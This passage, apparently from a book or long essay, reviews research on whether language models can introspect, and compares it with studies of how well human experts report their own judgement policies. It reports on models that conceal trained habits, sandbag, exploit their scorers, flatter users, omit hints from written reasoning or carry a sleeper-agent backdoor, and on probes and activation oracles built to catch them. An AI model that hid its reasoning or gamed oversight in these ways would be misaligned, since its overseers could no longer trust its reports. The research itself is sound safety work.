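The second kind of evidence is concept injection. Singh and colleagues accept that it tests privileged access, since nothing in the input reveals the injection. But in Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection were also the only unusual ones, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have done just as well at identifying them. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third type of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its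 activations unchanged.

The researchers could not test the Claude models, which outsiders cannot alter, so they used open ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected injections well above chance, Llama apparently better than Claude had. But both also reported an injected thought when the prompt had only told them to be obsessed with something. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama was right about as often as chance, because it favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish altered activations from a manipulated prompt.

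Defenders of model introspection can make several replies, and some of them rest on points that Singh and colleagues concede.

- The classifiers show that a model *could* have guessed the labels from the input, not that it did. And a model has little reason to be able to report arbitrary labels that correspond to nothing it uses.
- Telling a model that it is obsessed with oceans does change its activations, because everything in the prompt does. A model that then reports a thought about oceans is right about the thought and wrong about where it came from. People make this mistake when they take a remembered joke for their own. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source.
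- Lindsey required the model to name the concept, which a general sense of oddness would not make possible. This is a good reply for Opus 4.1, but it may not help other models. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that models can detect an injection without being able to identify it.
- Singh and colleagues require a model to *represent* its own states, and not merely to react to them. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Lindsey did not claim to have demonstrated such representations directly.

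The last point matters more to philosophers than to a questioner, who would be satisfied with a reliable threshold. But the reports are unreliable. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether their computation had changed. Their answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones 50.07% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models were small, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, and larger ones may do better, as Llama 3.1 70B seems to have done.

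Ferrara also found that the models' activations contained the information needed for a correct report. A simple classifier reading the activations could detect whether there had been an alteration with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model trained to make this kind of report was right on all 200 of its test trials. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it expressed less confidence in that answer when something had. Similarly, the typists slowed down after mistakes that they did not report.

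### Training models to report on themselves

If a model has the information and only fails to report it, training might teach it to do so. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, using the same idea as the study of people choosing between homes. They invented 100 characters with random preferences. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat and might care a lot about ceiling height and prefer less floor space. The models saw 50 choices by each character, but never the preferences behind them, and learned to choose the same way.

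The researchers then asked the models, in a new conversation, how heavily they were weighing each feature. The models could not guess the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and they could not look back at their choices. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights estimated from their choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
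| Original model, guessing the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the models were reporting on characters not covered by their training in reporting. That training also improved their reports on choices they had not been trained to make, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. For these choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The higher figures approach the best ones for people choosing homes, which were a little above 0.80.

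Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it, separately, to describe Macbeth's tastes accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside Qwen3 32B for a way to tell introspection from this separately learned habit. They trained it on the same kind of choices and examined it at two points in training. At the first, it already chose well (a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences) but described its preferences poorly (0.25). At the second, it chose slightly better (0.92) and described them far better (0.83), though nobody had trained it to describe them.

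Between those points, the preferences had apparently moved earlier in the series of layers through which the network processes its input. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough for the parts of the network that produce descriptions to use it. When they trained only the earlier layers of a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, its descriptions improved. They also found that models that described their preferences accurately had more overlap between the parts of the network used for choosing and those used for describing. This is some evidence that the descriptions depend on the preferences. It may also help explain why Claude's account of how it adds didn't match how it actually adds, although nobody has tested that.

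Preferences are still rather simple to report. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained explainer models to answer harder questions, such as whether a model would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if someone removed the words "Hint: B". They also asked what the model would output if part of its activations came from a different sentence. They found the correct answers by making each change and observing the result. The table shows how often each explainer correctly predicted the output of Qwen3 8B.

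| Explainer | After removing a hint | After altering activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained to explain | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 71.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 35.3% | 18.8% |

Qwen explained itself better than Llama explained it, as privileged access would predict. The untrained model's answers credited the hint with making a difference only 8.6% of the time, though the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint made a difference in about half the cases.

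The advantage seems to come from similarity, not from being the same model. In a third task, the explainers had to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers connected the two models. Li and colleagues think an explainer does well when its own activations resemble those of the model it explains. Even the "self-explaining" models were trained copies that described the original. If this is privileged access, it differs from the human kind because similar models share it.

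A developer may want to know about habits that nobody thought to ask about. In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, which makes any of the copies describe its habit when asked. They also attached the adapter to models with habits that were not in the adapter's training.

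One test used 56 models that had hidden habits, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit them. An investigating AI found the habit in 59% of cases with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The adapter also helped with a model that had learned dozens of ways to exploit the system that scored its answers. That model admitted 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter, up from 2 without it. Like many human experts, it listed its habits without giving the reason behind them, which in its case was to get high scores.

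The adapter's main weakness is false confessions. When a model has none of the habits in the training set, the adapter tends to make it claim some of them anyway. In another test, two models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33% of answers with the adapter, but models that did not underperform also reported it in about 16% of answers. A developer can use such reports as leads to investigate, but they would be poor grounds for condemning a model. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

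### Why written reasoning is not a report on activations

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles a think-aloud report and, like one, has the advantage of being produced during the task instead of afterwards. But a model does a great deal of computation for each word it writes. Claude added 36 and 59 while producing a single answer, so a transcript would not have shown how it did so.

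A model's written reasoning also differs from a think-aloud report in that it can be part of how the model solves the problem. Each written step becomes input to the next, so a model that writes "carry the 1" before giving its answer may then use the 1 to work out that answer. People who think aloud, by contrast, mostly reach the same answers as people who work in silence.

A language model's account of its own reasoning may or may not match how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives examples of both from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When a user suggested an answer to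 a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that would lead to it.

Omissions from a model's account of its reasoning are easier to count than false steps. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. It gave other reasons for A, just as the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right credited the quality.

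In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are from early 2025, and newer ones may mention hints more or less often.

These figures show what models mention unprompted. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model might leave out an influence it could report if asked. Training might also make written reasoning more complete, but developers are wary of rewarding models for how their reasoning looks, because the models might learn to hide the parts that score badly.

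Karl Duncker held that think-aloud reports are fairly reliable only for what they positively contain. When a language model's account doesn't mention a hint, that is likewise very weak evidence that the hint had no effect. But the cosine example shows that the account may include a step that never happened, so a reader can't rely on everything it contains either. An admission such as "the user suggested 4, so I'll check that" is more credible than most statements in these accounts, because little would lead a model to invent it.

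### Which questions deserve more trust

Suppose that a company uses a language model to rank job applicants, and a manager wants to know why one of them came first.

One of the better questions the manager can ask is how much experience counted compared with qualifications. Even without special training, GPT-4o was moderately accurate at reporting such weights when there were only five features and each had a name. A correlation of 0.46 still leaves a lot of room for error, so the manager should treat the reply as a rough ranking.

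The manager can also ask the model how likely it is to be right about a fact, such as whether an applicant's degree course covers accounting. The evidence on such estimates is mixed, but they concern the answer rather than the process behind it, so they can be tested. Someone can check a few hundred replies and see how often the answers marked "90% sure" were correct.

A manager can usefully ask the model "What are the arguments for this applicant?" as long as the manager judges the arguments on their merits and doesn't take them as a record of how the model reached its decision. The arguments may be sound even if they played no part in the ranking, just as "carry the 1" is a sound way to add even if the model adds some other way.

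When a manager asks a model that ranks applicants, "Did the applicant's name affect your decision?", the answer deserves very little trust, especially if it is no. Models often fail to mention such influences, and untrained Qwen3 8B usually denied that a hint had changed its answer when it had. The manager can change the name and run the ranking again. The answer to "How did you calculate the score?" is no more trustworthy, because the model will probably describe the usual method even if it used another. It is safer to have the model write out the calculation first and use that result, since anyone can check the arithmetic.

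The model's answers about what it noticed or felt while reading the applications deserve the least trust. Under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept one time in five, and the manager couldn't tell a genuine report from an embellishment. A confident tone doesn't make an answer reliable, since Claude expressed no doubt when it wrongly said it had carried the 1.

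## How to find out what a model knows without relying on its word

A manager who doubts a model's explanation of how it ranked applicants can change an applicant's name and run the ranking again. This works because the manager can see both results. Sometimes people need to know about something they cannot see, but the model has information about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of getting such information out of a model. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but does not state, so it is close to what Polanyi called tacit knowledge.

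### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and an AI system operates a great many locks and other devices. The system chooses what to do as follows:

1. A neural network called the predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries it out.
2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a second network learns to imitate their judgements.
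3. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one with the best rating.

Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them only by the video. If a plan lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, the video looks fine and the plan gets a good rating. But the predictor could not have predicted that video correctly without taking the swap or the tampering into account, so the information people need is somewhere inside the predictor.

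The obvious remedy is to train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

However, two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator would find the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two give the same answers in simple cases. But if a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera without leaving a visible sign, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator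 reports that it is safe.

Human labelling mistakes favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 10 wrong. A perfect direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels and scores 990, while a perfect human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 1,000.

More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, since a more capable system might find plans that fool every camera. Their argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. They thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, but they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

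### Knowledge a model cannot report and knowledge it withholds

Researchers could not tell whether the lime kiln operator was unable or unwilling to say more. The same doubt arises with language models. When Claude gave a wrong account of how it adds, nothing suggested it was hiding a better one, but researchers have also built models that do hide things.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, worked with several models trained by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues. Some gave answers suited to a user of a particular gender, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Others played the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without saying it.

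A model that cannot state what it knows can look the same from outside as one that is concealing it, because either can give a fluent denial or a plausible wrong answer. In both cases the model's behaviour shows that it has the information, because its sums are right or its hints fit the word, but it does not show why the model fails to state it.

A different kind of prompt can sometimes show whether a model can put what it knows into words. Of the methods that did not look inside the models, the best was to have the model write the user's next message, beginning with words such as "The secret is". A correct completion shows that the model could put the secret into words all along, but a wrong one doesn't show that it couldn't, because another prompt might have worked.

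The form of a question also matters when a model isn't hiding anything. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. The models answered over 80% of open questions correctly, but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Someone who asked only yes-or-no questions would have concluded that the models never learned the facts.

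Training a model to report accurately may help if it cannot say what it knows, but a model that withholds information could also mislead its trainers. Methods that read the activations directly do not depend on the model's cooperation in the same way.

### How a probe works

The simplest of these methods is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Suppose that a model reads restaurant reviews and that we record two of its activations, *a* and *b*, for each review. (A real model has thousands.)

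| Review | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely soup" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Kind waiter" | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| "Cold soup" | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| "Rude waiter" | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Neither number alone separates the good reviews from the bad ones. For instance, *a* is higher for "Rude waiter" than for "Lovely soup". But *a* − *b* is positive for both good reviews and negative for both bad ones, and training on the labels can find this rule. If a new review produces the activations 3 and 1, the difference is 2, so the probe classifies the review as good without access to its text.

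A successful probe does not show that the model relies on *a* − *b* when it recommends a restaurant. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such methods. The model may have computed the information and never used it again. The probe may also have detected something that merely accompanies the property of interest, such as review length, since short reviews might tend to be bad ones. A complicated probe can also compute much of the property itself, or fit accidental patterns in the examples.

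To check whether a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading what the model knows, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training a second probe on labels assigned at random. If the first probe gets 90% right with the real labels and the second gets 85% right with random ones, the first result is weak evidence about what the model knows. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information, since the information may be there in a form too complex for the probe to read.

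For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved well when its prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and harmfully when it indicated 2024. They recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", subtracted those with the answer "no", and used the difference as a probe. They built it without using the trigger or any examples of harmful behaviour. Yet in more than 99% of pairs of one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe gave the higher score to the prompt with the trigger.

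That alarm is impressive, but the model was easy to catch. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the trigger changed the activations so much that many different probes would have detected it. A model that learned a bad behavior in ordinary training might show a much fainter difference. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to raise an alarm or suggest a hypothesis, but advise against using them to judge a model's safety.

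### Changing the activations to see what the model uses

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information and watching the output. One method, amnesic probing, erases the information a probe found. In the restaurant example, it would move each pair of activations to the nearest pair with a difference of zero. "Kind waiter" (5 and 4) and "Rude waiter" (4 and 5) would both become 4.5 and 4.5, and the model would finish its calculation with those numbers. If it then recommends the restaurant with the rude waiter as readily as the other one, it must have been using the difference.

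If a model's recommendations stay the same after a piece of information is erased from it, the result is harder to interpret than a change would be, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else. Erasing it can also damage other information that overlaps with it, which would make the erased information seem more important than it is.

Activation patching copies information from one run of the model into another instead of erasing it. Researchers could take the difference of −1 from "Rude waiter" and give it to "Lovely soup", changing the latter's numbers from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2. If the model now advises against the restaurant with the lovely soup, the difference is enough to affect its advice. The researchers who traced how Claude adds used a similar swap to check their findings.

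People who interview human experts have no experiment as good as this one. Nobody can erase a nurse's impression that a baby looks pale, leave everything else in her mind unchanged, and see whether she still calls the doctor.

### When nobody knows the right answers

A probe needs labelled examples, so it does not solve the problem of the vault. If people label the videos, the probe may learn to detect what people believe about them. Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to train a probe on easy questions and apply it to hard ones. The other uses no labels, and instead searches the activations for something that fits the rule that if "yes" is the true answer to a question, "no" is false.

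Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches and some prompt-based methods on two Llama 3.1 models. They found that properties other than truth also behave like this. Most methods sorted a set of political statements by whether they leaned left or right, even though the prompt asked which were true. Many methods were also as confident about political opinions, which have no factual answer, as about solutions to arithmetic problems. Others got worse at recognising malicious computer commands when their training examples included few or none.

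Combining several probes sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all three kinds of test. In practice, failures might also go unnoticed, because people would use these methods on questions they cannot answer themselves, with no correct answers to check the results against.

### Asking a second model about the first one's activations

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues took a copy of the model they wanted to study and trained it on about a million examples. Each prompt contained recorded activations and a question. Some questions were about the instructions the original model had received, and others were about the text it was reading. The largest group was about the words just before or after the point where the activations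 were recorded.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets that did not appear in the text. The oracle named the secret word in Taboo 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. When a model followed instructions hidden in a code, the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But for one of the three kinds of secret, a method that only used prompts beat the oracle. They acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and that nobody had trained them to express doubt.

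*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports disappointing results from testing the oracles on a model solving ordinary problems. Of 77 answers, 49% were vague enough to fit almost any problem, such as one describing the model as "uncertain about its calculations". Other answers were specific but wrong. When the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

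An oracle may answer correctly without reading the model's thoughts. Because it learns to recover nearby words, it can reconstruct the text and answer from that, as anyone with a copy could. It can also answer from its own general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that descriptions of activations often reflect what the describing model knows rather than what is in the activations. Barez and colleagues call such shortcuts severe and common.

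Jakkli and colleagues devised a good test of whether the oracle responds to what a model knows or only to the words the model is processing. They gave a model two versions of each problem, one with all the necessary facts and one with some missing, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. Then they inserted the same few neutral words into its reasoning on both versions and showed the oracle only the activations for those words. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, so it was probably responding to the words.

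Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of the poor results came from how people scored the answers. On one test, an oracle had to detect when a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. It was right only half the time, because it nearly always said no. But in 83% of pairs made up of one case with flattery and one without, it leaned more towards "yes" on the case with flattery.

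Their own oracles make things up less often, but still frequently. Asking the same question several times helps. On the Taboo task, an oracle named the right word 47% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, 94% of those were right, but they had to discard four-fifths of the cases. They add that people can often learn just as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

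An oracle can also have latent knowledge of its own. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that failed to name a concept after further training on that concept. A simple probe could still detect the concept inside the oracle, and the oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer.

### Whether the descriptions are just plausible stories

People use oracles to avoid relying on a language model's account of itself, but an oracle's answer is also text from a language model. A sceptic can therefore object that oracles only replace one plausible story with another.

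In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to build a check into their method by training two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so a description unrelated to the activation would score badly.

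The descriptions still contain inventions. When a text mentions a dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* first trained the describing model on statements that another model had deliberately made false, then trained the pair in the usual way. The second model could recover 68% of the variation in the activations from the resulting descriptions, nearly as much as the 70% from a normally trained pair, even though 99.3% of the claims in the descriptions were implausible. One likely reason the recovery stayed high is that the descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may give the second model most of the information it needs.

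The experiment used a small, fairly old model and limited training data. With Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were plausible, compared with about a quarter of claims about particular names and details. Accurate rebuilding does not guarantee that a description is true.

A better reply from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is that people can test an individual description. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The description of its activations at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, then had the second model turn the original and edited versions into activations. When they added the difference to Claude's activations, its next line ended in "mouse" or "house" about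 half the time.

This shows that the words in the description are connected to what the model does. It is weaker evidence that Claude had been planning a rabbit, since a push towards mice might produce a mouse whatever Claude had planned. But earlier researchers had used another method to find the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Another of their cases is more persuasive because the evidence came from outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. The descriptions suggested that it took these users for native Russian speakers. This led the researchers to search the training data for a cause, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

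The sceptic is right that nobody should believe a model's description of how it does a task merely because it sounds sensible. But researchers can use the description to decide where to look, as they would use a cue that a nurse reports, and they can test it on the model far more directly than they could test the cue on the nurse.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Probes can find only what somebody thought to look for, and oracles have to answer in existing words. A model that is better than any human at something may have knowledge that nobody has a word for. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network nevertheless contained many concepts that human players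 use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack, in four steps:

1. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They searched for a weighted sum of activations that was higher throughout the preferred sequence. This resembles a probe, except that nobody had to label the positions.
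2. They tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions. They kept a concept only if the earlier version did not already know it and then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They removed another 27% of the remainder because these were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.
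4. For each remaining concept they planned to teach, they collected positions in which it led to the best plan, and used them as puzzles.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

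| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

The study had only four players, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group studied other strong moves by AlphaZero, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with world champions, who routinely look for such moves, but they call the study only a proof of concept.

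One of the puzzles shows why examples suited this knowledge. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for two lesser pieces and still have the better position.

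Every grandmaster knows the old advice to provoke a weakness. The new part seems to be when AlphaZero follows it and what AlphaZero combines it with. Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new concept in words makes it sound like the old concepts those words already stand for. They offer a rough summary of this one and admit that it may not capture the whole idea.

Because the researchers taught with examples, they did not need a description. Chess players are used to learning from sets of puzzles on one theme, and they can pick up a pattern that the teacher has not named. The researchers could also use the players' moves to measure what they had learned, without asking them to explain it. This method probably works best with pupils who already know nearly everything else about the subject, and Schut and colleagues suspect that weaker players would need a different kind of teaching.

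If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, the knowledge passed from a machine to people while remaining tacit. Chick sexers also learned from examples for decades before Biederman and Shiffrar described what the sexers were seeing, so someone may eventually put AlphaZero's concepts into words too.

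## How to check whether an account is correct

Behaviour can show whether an account is correct, just as the grandmasters' moves showed how much they had learned from AlphaZero's puzzles. There are three checks:

- Give the account to someone who doesn't know what the performer will do next, and see whether it helps them predict it.
- Have someone else follow the account, and see whether they perform better.
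- Change something that the performer calls important, leave everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose a loan officer says she decides mainly by an applicant's income. A colleague can test this by using income to predict her next fifty decisions. A trainee can apply it, and the bank can see whether fewer of his loans go bad. Or someone can give her two applications that differ only in income and see whether her decisions differ. These tests may give different results. The trainee might do well by looking at income even if the officer relies on something else, so his success would show that the advice is useful, but not that it describes how she decides.

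### How to capture a policy

Policy capturing is a method for estimating how much each piece of information influenced a person's judgements. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe it as recovering "the consistent policy underlying inconsistent judgments". A researcher collects the person's judgements on many cases, fits a model to them (usually a weighted sum), and compares the fitted weights with those the person states.

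Here is a small example with invented numbers. The loan officer rates eight applicants from 0 (certain to refuse) to 100 (certain to approve).

| Income | Savings | Time in present job | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | short | 28 |
| low | low | long | 37 |
| low | high | short | 62 |
| low | high | long | 63 |
| high | low | short | 41 |
| high | low | long | 44 |
| high | high | short | 69 |
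| high | high | long | 76 |

To find the effect of income, we take her average rating of the four applicants with high incomes, 57.5, and subtract her average for the other four, 47.5, which gives 10 points. We do the same for savings and time in the job, and then ask her to divide 100 points among the three according to their importance.

| Feature | Difference in average rating | Share of the total | Points she gave it |
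|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 22% | 50 |
| Savings | 30 | 67% | 30 |
| Time in job | 5 | 11% | 20 |

She thinks income matters most, but savings moved her ratings three times as much. We can also use the fitted weights to predict her ratings, starting from her overall average of 52.5 and adding or subtracting half of each difference. For an applicant with a high income, low savings and a short time in the job, the prediction is 52.5 + 5 − 15 − 2.5 = 40, and her actual rating was 41.

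A real study needs more cases than this, because people are inconsistent and a few odd ratings could change the weights. It should also test the model on cases that the researcher did not use to fit it.

### What brokers and doctors said and did

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies by how likely their share price was to rise substantially within a year. Each description contained 11 facts, such as the dividend and the trend in profits. The brokers then divided 100 points among the facts to show how much weight they had given each one. Broker A's stated weights were extremely close to the weights fitted to his ratings, and Broker B's were less accurate. Broker A had recruited B because he thought they chose shares in a similar way, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32.

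Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, reviewed many studies of this kind and concluded that people have a moderate understanding of their own weights. They tend to overrate minor facts and underrate the few that matter most. In one study, 98% of participants said they had used all four facts available, but only 26% had. (The more recent study of people choosing homes found much closer agreement.)

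Harries also studied British family doctors, who decided whether to prescribe drugs for invented patients. On average, only four of the 12 or 13 facts about each patient influenced a doctor's decisions. The doctors' stated policies were more alike than the policies they followed, as one would expect if their statements came partly from what all doctors learn.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests a more specific explanation. Thirty family doctors had to choose which facts to look at before each decision. The importance they gave to the facts was in line with how they had selected them, but not with how much the facts had affected their decisions. A doctor who says "I always consider smoking" may therefore be right that she looks at it, even if it doesn't change what she prescribes. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what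 they attend to. An interviewer could ask experts which facts they looked at, and work out the influence of each fact from their decisions.

### When an honest expert looks mistaken

A mismatch between stated and fitted weights can also be the researcher's fault. Suppose the loan officer says, truthfully, that she ignores income and goes only by savings. People with high incomes usually have more savings, so her ratings will rise with income anyway. If income and savings have a correlation of 0.8 and her ratings follow savings perfectly, her ratings will also have a correlation of 0.8 with income.

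*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, calculated each fact's weight by dividing the size of its correlation with the judgements by the total for all the facts. For the loan officer, this formula would give savings 1 ÷ 1.8 = 56% and income 44%, so she would seem badly mistaken about income, which she never used.

Regression can separate the effects of income and savings on the ratings, because it estimates the effect of income among people with similar savings. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends regression weights in the original units, such as rating points per £1,000 of savings, because they should not change when facts such as income and savings become more or less correlated. But if nearly everyone with a high income also has high savings, the data contain too little information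 for any method to separate the two effects.

Researchers can invent applicants for whom the two vary independently, but the unusual combinations may lead people to judge differently than they normally would. In an experiment by Reilly and Doherty that Harries cites, students judged potential room-mates. Their stated and fitted weights agreed better when the room-mates' qualities were correlated as in real life than when the researchers had made them independent.

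The model can also have the wrong form. In a weighted sum, a fact always pushes the judgement in the same direction, but a high dividend raised Broker A's rating of a company when its profit margins were falling and lowered it when they were rising. (When Slovic showed him this, he explained that a promising company should be putting its money into growth.) The two effects almost cancelled out. On a nine-point scale, his average rating was 5.56 for companies with low dividends and 5.67 for those with high ones, so a weighted sum would suggest that he ignored dividends.

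Broker A had chosen the 11 facts himself, as the fewest he could comfortably work with. Five of them had no detectable effect on his ratings on their own, but four of those five had an effect in combination with another fact. Only the number of shares had no detectable effect either alone or in combination.

*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* similarly found that when people said they used facts in combination, their own rules explained part of their judgements that a weighted sum had missed. But using the wrong kind of model can't explain every mismatch. Harries tested whether it caused the doctors' apparent errors and concluded that it did not.

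The result also depends on how importance is measured. Some researchers measure how much of the variation in the ratings each fact explains, which in effect squares the differences. The loan officer's 10, 30 and 5 become 100, 900 and 25, and the share for savings rises from 67% to 88%. When Slovic used a measure of this kind, both brokers' stated weights looked very wrong. He preferred the other measure partly because experts ought to have some insight into their own weights. That assumption is sensible, but because it influenced his choice of measure, his study is weaker evidence that experts have this insight.

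Finally, the account and the judgements must be about the same question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish family doctors judged patients with back pain. They gave more weight to present pain when rating how severe a case was, and more weight to the patient's motivation when rating the risk of future disability. If a doctor accurately described how they made one of these judgements, the description would look mistaken when compared with the other judgement.

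### Whether someone else can follow the account

People don't naturally describe what they do by dividing up 100 points, and they may do better in their own words. Harries cites an experiment by Ekegren in which people explained their policies well enough for others to reproduce their judgements.

In another experiment, by Mathews and colleagues, people picked up the rules of a task through practice and described what they had learned. Others who followed the descriptions did better than chance but always worse than the people who wrote them. That gap gives a rough idea of how much a description leaves out, though the followers had also had less practice.

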